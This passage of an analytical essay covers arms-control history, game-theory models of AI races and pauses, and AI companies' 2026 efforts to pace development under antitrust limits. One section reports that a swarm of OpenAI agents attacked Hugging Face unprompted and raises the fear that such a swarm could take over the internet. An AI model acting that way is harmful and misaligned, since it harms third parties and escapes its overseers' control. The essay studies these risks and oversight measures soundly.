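For the five restraints that took effect, the median delay was 15 years from the recognition of the danger but only 7 from the first formal proposal. The delay in a single case can change even more with the starting date. The ozone delay falls from 15 years to 4 if counted from the discovery of the ozone hole. The naval delay rises from 7 years to 17 if counted from 1906, when Britain launched the first modern battleship. The nuclear nonproliferation treaty's delay doubles from 12 years to 24 if counted from the Baruch Plan, arguably the first proposal to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The term "working checks" is just as open to interpretation, since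 nuclear inspectors had little power to look for undeclared sites until 1997.

Neither starting date is clearly right. Counting from when the danger appeared includes years in which nobody tried to negotiate, while counting from the proposal makes diplomacy look faster than it is, because governments tend to propose agreements that already have a chance. Even counting from the proposal, diplomacy was slow compared with the race Baruch was trying to stop. The Soviet Union tested its bomb a little over three years after he spoke, and only the naval treaty took effect faster than that.

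### What might explain the pattern

Four features could explain why some restraints worked better than others:

| Restraint | Few parties | Visible violations | Substitutes | Low military value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Two that mattered most | Only with inspectors | None | No | No agreement |
| Naval limits | Five | Yes | Cruisers and aircraft | No | Lapsed in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No | At declared sites | Protection by allies | No | Nine nuclear states |
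| Biological Weapons Convention | No | No | Nuclear weapons, for some | Disputed | Large secret violation |
| INF Treaty | Two | With inspectors | Missiles on ships and aircraft | No | Ended in 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol | Few producers, many members | Yes, in the air | Yes | Yes | Almost complete phase-out |

Having few parties simplifies talks but explains little about why these agreements succeeded or failed. The Baruch Plan failed mainly because two governments disagreed, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members. The Biological Weapons Convention was easy to sign because the weapons had low military value, but Soviet leaders evidently thought they were worth having. Substitutes greatly helped efforts to limit CFCs, but they weakened the naval limits because a navy that could not build battleships could spend the money on other weapons.

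Being able to detect violations probably matters most when rivals have a strong reason to cheat. Both the naval limits and the INF Treaty depended on each side seeing what the other was doing, and the worst secret violation happened where nobody could check. But detection can't stop a country from leaving an agreement openly. Six cases are also too few to separate the effects of four features that can combine in sixteen ways, and anyone who fills in a table of these features already knows how each case ended, which may bias their judgments.

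Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful agreements between the United States and its rivals are impossible because the United States wants stability while its rivals want to overturn the existing order. This goes too far, since the United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals and still destroyed a whole class of missiles. But opposed aims do explain Japan's exit from the naval limits better than any problem with inspections.

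These cases also make agreement look easier than it is. Historians write more about treaties than about talks that produced nothing, and five of the six restraints in the table took effect. Of the five other attempts that Coe and Vaynman discuss, only SALT I succeeded. Limits on armies, limits on air forces, the 1964 missile freeze and a settlement with Iraq all failed. Adding these five attempts lowers the success rate from five in six to six in eleven, and that count still excludes weapons that governments never tried to limit. It also omits cases where governments dropped a weapon without needing a treaty, but these are unlikely to make up for the missing failures. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the failures were not confined to minor rivalries.

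### After the last American–Russian treaty

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country to deploy up to 1,550 long-range warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections had stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026), and Russia stopped sharing data in 2023 because of American support for Ukraine.

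In September 2025, Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for another year. President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said that it would respect the limits as long as the United States did. American officials wanted a new treaty that covered Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. One of them called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate" (RFE/RL 2026). China refused to join because its arsenal is much smaller.

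Informal limits are less risky if neither side can quickly exceed them. *The Aftermath*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, estimates how fast the United States could add warheads. Bombers could be loaded within days or weeks, since hundreds of weapons are stored at their bases. Adding a realistic 400 to 500 warheads to submarines would take many months, because each one would have to return to port. Land-based missiles could carry up to 400 more, but refilling empty silos would probably take several years. Russia could make similar increases, and at the extreme both arsenals could nearly double.

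The United States can still detect some violations without inspectors. It concluded from its own intelligence that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but saw no large breach. FAS therefore suggests that a future agreement could rely on satellites, with each side helping the other count its launchers and bombers.

In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, released a "peace declaration" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Putin said that nobody would be forced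 to comply with the declaration.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force, but in May 2026 its members failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document at their review conference. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it, and objected that the document no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference's president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes more narrowly that such conferences should not focus on regional disputes, which also caused the two earlier failures.

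The attacks may do more damage than the missing document. The sites were under international safeguards, which require governments to declare their nuclear facilities and let inspectors in. A government that fears attack now has more reason to worry that declaring a site will help its enemies target it.

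## When rivals in an AI race would choose restraint

Negotiators had years to argue about battleships and missiles, but people who expect advanced AI to give its first builder a decisive advantage doubt that rivals will have that long. No such race has finished yet, so researchers have studied it with mathematical models. These models can show which assumptions lead to restraint and how much the result depends on each one, but they can't predict what a particular government or company will do.

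### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's safe success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

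How far *n* teams cut their safety depends on what they know. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*). A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. If everyone knows everything, the leading team chooses its lead over the second team divided by *e*. (Safety stops at 1 in all three cases.) With capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

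| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and so do extra teams in most situations. Less obviously, knowing about rivals' progress can also add danger, because a leader who sees a rival close behind will cut corners on safety to stay ahead. This is a problem for arms control, which relies on each side seeing what the other is doing.

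The result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, the first state wins with probability

e^(m*k*₁) ÷ (e^(m*k*₁) + e^(m*k*₂))

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 98% of the time if *m* is 20. In their main example, sharing information raises the risk only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, cutting corners gains a close rival less, and states that discover they are far apart compete less.

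Emery-Xu and colleagues offer thin historical evidence. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race that secrecy made worse. They treat the space race as one that began because the Sputnik satellite publicly proved how close the rivals were. But both races involved the same two countries at the same time, so it is hard to attribute one to secrecy and the other to openness.

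A laggard's choices matter as well as the leader's. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A leader may also be able to persuade a laggard to hold back. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, much as nuclear powers offered help with civilian reactors. When the rewards for being first are high, this exchange works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small.

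### When two firms would rather slow down

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once. Real developers watch one another and adjust, so a firm could slow down for as long as its rival does. *Pacing* means slowing the growth of the most capable AI systems so that safety work can keep up. In September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had endorsed pacing, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them.

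In their model, each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of institutions' readiness, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time, at a rate λ that may rise with the distance. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns

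profit = e^(α*A* − β*B*)

so its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. Both firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

The simplest case has the same λ everywhere above the threshold. Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both keep to speed *g*, they never face a disaster and their profits grow at *g*(α − β). If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them. As multiples of current profit, the two futures are worth

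joint pacing = 1 ÷ (*r* − *g*(α − β))

joint racing = 1 ÷ (*r* + λ − (α − β))

Pacing pays at least as well as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

If safety advances at half the firms' top speed and α − β is 0.1, this cutoff is 0.05. That is roughly a 5% chance of disaster per year if the model's unit of time is a year.

This comparison of payoffs does not show that the firms will pace, since both players in a prisoner's dilemma would also be better off cooperating. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone, whatever position the two have reached. They find a second cutoff at (1 − *g*)α. Below the lower cutoff, always racing is an equilibrium, and tied firms cannot keep pacing forever in any equilibrium where they respond only to their current positions. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the upper cutoff,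 pacing is still an equilibrium but always racing is not.

The cutoffs differ because of the rival's response. A firm that slows from full speed to *g* gives up (1 − *g*)α of profit growth. If its rival slows down too, the first firm regains (1 − *g*)β. Slowing down together is therefore worthwhile at a lower level of danger than slowing down alone.

The table applies the formulas to invented values of 0.2 for α, 0.1 for β, 0.5 for *g* and 0.25 for *r*. Its last column covers a version of the model in which firms can hide their progress until they release a product:

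| Hazard λ per year | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibria when progress is visible | Longest hidden period that still allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 5.0 | 5.3 | Racing | None |
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 5.0 | Both | Zero |
| 0.06 | 5.0 | 4.8 | Both | 1.1 years |
| 0.08 | 5.0 | 4.3 | Both | 4.3 years |
| 0.12 | 5.0 | 3.7 | Pacing | Any |

In the middle rows, the firms face something like a stag hunt, since each would pace if it expected the other to. A firm that expects its rival to race no matter what will also race, although both would earn more if they both paced.

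The result in the last row only rules out a strategy of racing in every position. It doesn't show that tied firms will never race. Above the upper cutoff, a firm that is ahead will slow down against a racing rival, because it has a safe period until the rival catches up. A firm that is level with a racing rival can't gain a safe period by slowing down, since the rival will cross the threshold anyway. In the version with hidden progress, joint racing remains an equilibrium at every level of risk, although Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test of equilibrium there.

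Pacing can also come too late. Existing systems stay dangerous during a pause, so firms well above the threshold would face high risk throughout a long pause. With the invented values and a hazard of 0.08, two tied firms do better by pausing only if safety research needs less than about 15 months to catch up with them. If it needs longer, they do better by continuing to race, even though both would have preferred to pace from the start.

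Hidden progress makes cheating more attractive, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. The effect is strongest when pacing is only slightly better than racing. At a hazard of 0.06, pacing fails if firms can hide their progress for more than 13 months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten this period by letting outside evaluators track their unreleased systems.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information is dangerous, but teams in their model choose only once, so they can use it only to learn how close the race is. Firms that can keep adjusting can also use it to catch a rival that speeds up, and the prospect of being caught helps keep both of them slow. Real AI development is closer to the second situation, so I think transparency is more likely to help than to hurt, at least once rivals want to pace themselves.

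Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so firms that also cared about harm to others would pace more readily than the model predicts. But both firms in the model know how large the hazard is and where the threshold lies, while real developers disagree about both. Disagreement makes restraint harder, because a firm that puts the hazard at 0.04 will race against one that puts it at 0.08. The model also has only two firms. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, considers larger groups and finds that cooperation can last if verification is affordable and punishment credible, but only sketches the proof.

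### When a moratorium would serve a state's own interest

A common objection to halting AI development is that no state would accept falling behind. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all economically relevant work) could serve a state's own interest.

In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe for both. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe −*C*. What matters is how large *C* is, and their formulas give these thresholds:

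| Situation | Both pausing is stable if *C* is above | Both racing is stable if *C* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, loser gets nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, loser gets nothing, luck matters more | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal rivals, loser gets 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader has an 80% chance of winning, loser gets nothing | 3.1 | 2.9 |

In the first row, a mutual pause can hold only if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so the states are again in a stag hunt. In the last row, the laggard is the obstacle to a mutual pause. If *C* is 3, the leader pauses but the laggard races, because racing is its best chance of winning.

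Anyone who takes a catastrophe to mean human extinction would probably put *C* far above 9. The model then implies that one of two equal rivals should pause even if the other races. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, open letters and new safety institutes as signs that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. These show growing concern, but they are weak evidence that a government would give up a lead.

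Two assumptions in the model make a pause look better than it might be. The first is that a state that pauses can still win without any risk, which makes the moratorium a slower but perfectly safe route to superintelligence. The second is that states can gain speed only by taking risks. This leaves out governments that think they can move fast and stay safe, and I suspect that many think so. The states also choose only once, a limit Roussel and colleagues acknowledge, so the model doesn't test whether a pause would last.

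### Why agreements to pause expire

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) examines a leading country and a follower that agree to pause AI development for 36 months while continuing safety research. Each must be able to respond in time if the other secretly resumes development. The leader has until the follower catches up to respond.

The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. The reason is that it advances partly by copying, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. If its own research moves at speed *a* and copying closes a share δ of the gap *G* each month, the catch-up time is

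ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) ÷ δ

Suppose copying closes 13.25% of the remaining gap each month and the follower's own research closes another 3.4% of the original gap each month. At its starting speed the follower would catch up in six months, but copying slows as the gap shrinks, so catching up takes 12.

This simple formula keeps research speed constant. In the full model, both countries keep installing computing power during the pause, doubling it every six months. A follower that cheats later starts from the same place with more computing power, so it catches up sooner. The leader then has less time to respond, even though the visible gap has not changed.

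Gan then asks whether monitoring can make up for the lost time. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a secret advance that goes unanswered 3.2. If monitoring would expose cheating at a rate of *m* per month, a cheater escapes a window of *w* months with probability e^(−*mw*). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) + 3.2 × e^(−*mw*)

which requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so *m* can be at most 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

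| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Monitoring needed, *m* | Value of cooperating after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring, so this agreement could not last the planned 36 months.

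Other terms and circumstances would move the date:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months after cheating comes to light | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
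| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer. Gan lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Unlike the other figures, the 31.8 months for cheaper monitoring marks the point where the game no longer applies, not a breakdown in cooperation. By then so little of the pause remains that it would end before a cheater could catch up.

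The last row of the table is the most worrying for near-equal rivals. A follower six months behind but with the leader's computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, which is shorter than the critical window from the first day, so an agreement could not begin. Halving the cost of monitoring would let it begin by reducing the critical window to 3.45 months.

All the dates rest on illustrative inputs. Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence, and took the follower's lag and catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The dates also hold only if being overtaken during the pause is decisive in itself. In the example, a leader that waited out the full pause while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, so the follower would need some way to use its temporary lead.

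The standard of deterrence is also low. At the start of the pause, the required monitoring would have only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a government worried about its survival might want better odds. The most monitoring that either country would pay for raises the chance to only 49%.

Gan also leaves out the security risk of transparency, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. In the model, monitoring costs money but never helps a rival find a data centre to attack or steal from. Including that risk would probably make the expiry date earlier and might prevent some agreements altogether.

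The general mechanism is more credible than any of the dates. As long as a cheater's hidden capacity grows during a pause, the other side has less and less time to respond. One possible remedy, which the example does not include, is for the agreement to limit computing power as well as research. In this model, the time to respond would then stop shrinking, though verifying the limit would have its own drawbacks.

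### Assumed speeds and measured ones

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms have a fixed top speed. Gan's model allows AI to speed up AI research, and assumes that at full speed it takes 18 months to go from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Recent measurements suggest that AI progress is fast and has been getting faster.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues measured time horizons for METR, an independent group that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. On tasks that mostly involve software, time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

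Part of the reason may be that AI now does much of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

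Researchers disagree about how long the acceleration will last. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation, in which each gain speeds up the next, would bring superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner but is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. Doubling the pace without running short of computing power counts against the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still slow research later.

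Acceleration makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model unless the danger rises with it. If the firms' top speed doubles while safety research stays at its old pace, the lower cutoff in the constant-hazard example triples, from 0.05 to 0.15. If AI also doubles the pace of safety research, the cutoff still doubles, to 0.10, because racing now makes profits grow faster. Faster progress probably also raises the hazard, which would favour pacing, so acceleration could make pacing easier or harder overall.

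The comparison is less ambiguous for treaties. The naval limits of the 1920s took two years to go from proposal to entry into force, the fastest of the agreements compared earlier. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a hundredfold in two years and nearly quadruple within Gan's critical window of 6.89 months. The trend may not continue that long, and time horizons measure work on software tasks, not military or political power. Still, rivals who began negotiating today would probably be bargaining over much more capable systems by the time they signed.

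Gan's expiry date moves only from month 18.9 to month 19.1 when full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, partly because both versions assume that the follower initially needs 12 months to catch up. If faster AI research cut that time to less than 6.89 months, neither country would agree to the pause.

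## What AI companies have done to slow down together

AI companies made individual promises to stop before they proposed slowing down together. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months, but no leading company did. That September Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised not to train or release models above a given level of danger until it had safeguards to match. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own policies within nine months.

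A promise like this becomes harder to keep as models go from fairly harmless to dangerous, because rivals can keep going while the company that made the promise stops. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that critics later held this against it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that expects its rival to race no matter what will race too, so Anthropic's decision doesn't prove that its leaders had stopped worrying. But rivals have little reason to hold back in return for a pledge that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep.

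### Employees ask for a way to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A later copy has 1,386 names, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace AI development deliberately, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outpace people's ability to control the results, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

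John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to create common knowledge, so that everyone would know that everyone else sees the possible need for coordination. That could help if the companies are in a stag hunt. Senior people at rival companies also described the danger in the same words, which helps because firms that disagree about the danger find it harder to slow down together. But the signatories could not commit their employers to anything. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, added that the effort would work only if it were international, and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

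### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay. Days earlier, an Anthropic employee had resigned and accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives" (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, unprompted. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

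Pacing, as Amodei uses the word, does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's check safety practices and report incidents | Any company, alone |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress | Rival companies, with government support |
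| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones | Governments, with some means of verification |

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Unlike slowing down, letting evaluators in does not put a company far behind its competitors. Evaluators do not slow AI development by themselves, but they could let rivals trust a later agreement to slow down.

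Amodei also wrote that if companies in democratic countries together slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. With Gan's illustrative catch-up time of 12 months, these companies could gain at most a year without an agreement with China. Two days after the essay appeared, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic".

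### What the other chief executives endorsed

Three of Amodei's rivals responded within nine hours, in posts quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work.

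Altman endorsed pacing by name, Hassabis endorsed the direction, and Musk endorsed the essay without saying which parts he agreed with. In the statements Berkowitz quotes, none of them accepted a specific limit or named a model his company would hold back.

Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not want to join an "AI OPEC", a reference to the oil exporters' cartel (Hoffman, 2026, *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*).

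On 29 September, Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside evaluator, and a committee of independent directors. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

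None of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance, which probably made the accord easier for Meta to sign. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### Why competitors cannot simply agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to fix prices or divide up customers, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering their reasons. Courts judge many other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it.

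The risk for AI companies therefore depends on what they agree to. Sharing ways to test for dangerous abilities is fairly safe, and so is a narrow technical standard that an open standards body has adopted. An agreement to delay every release until it passes a common test is riskier. Agreeing on a maximum rate of improvement is riskiest, because the companies would be promising each other to offer customers less than they could.

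Good motives may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down together. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. The argument for pacing AI development is similar to the one the engineers made.

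Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after the essay, seeking an injunction and triple damages. According to Stan, their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, relies on executives' public statements and press reports instead of leaked documents. The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

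Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. The plaintiffs treat this as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, companies will have less reason to ask whether a safety agreement is legal. But the plaintiffs have to show that public expressions of support amounted to an agreement and that the agreement harmed them. The companies could defend themselves partly by showing that they never slowed down.

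The companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one. The administration's term "moat-digging" means that the companies were trying to protect their position from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

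Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. The business lobby's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) prints their answers without names or a count, so the size of the majority is unclear. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for standards that suppress competition. Another thought Congress might write rules that technology would soon make obsolete, while agencies could amend guidance more easily.

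The experts meant tools such as the Justice Department's business review letters. A company describes what it plans to do, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Getting a letter could be much faster than passing legislation, but private plaintiffs can still sue, so companies with a letter could face cases like *Buist*. Guidance is probably enough for shared tests and standards, but a limit on the speed of development might need a law that requires or protects it.

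### What changed after the essay

Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators within five weeks of the essay. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which measures AI time horizons. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees had company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices.

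The second of two outside reviews of Anthropic had better terms than the first. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. For the assessment of AI research that METR published on 5 November, Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

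The evaluators also used their access to disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic said its redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster. Rivals need some information about Anthropic's progress to know whether it is pacing itself, but too much would help them compete. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem with arms inspections. Evaluators might avoid it by reporting only whether a company had stayed within an agreed limit, much as the sensor at the Soviet missile factory did. But the companies have not announced such a limit.

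There is less evidence that development slowed. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI introduced a personal assistant and other products that act more independently. In November Anthropic published test results for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, though probably not able to fully automate AI research. METR's observations date from 23 September, so Anthropic must have built most of the model before the essay, and publishing the results in November does not show that it broke its word. The seven weeks between METR's observations and publication could reflect extra caution or ordinary preparation.

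Even a real slowdown would be hard to detect this early. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would have grown by a factor of about 1.7 between 12 September and 5 December, compared with 1.3 at half that speed. Estimates for a single model are often uncertain by more than that difference. So a company that wanted people to believe it was slowing down would have to announce in advance what it would hold back. In September, Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that otherwise their appeals were a bid for favourable regulation or an election-season trick.

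Investors' expectations work against slowing down. Anthropic's share offering on 19 November raised more than $81 billion, the most ever, and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

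Large spending commitments make it harder for a company to slow down alone, but they don't necessarily rule out slowing down together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company owes 50 a year for computing power. It earns 60 if every company races, 55 if they all slow down, and 45 if it slows down alone and customers leave for better models. The company can pay its bills if everyone slows down, but not if it slows down alone. During a slowdown, it could also use the same computers for safety research or to serve existing customers. But companies may sign contracts they can afford only if capabilities keep growing at full speed, and then even a joint slowdown would bankrupt them.

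### An agreement about broken codes

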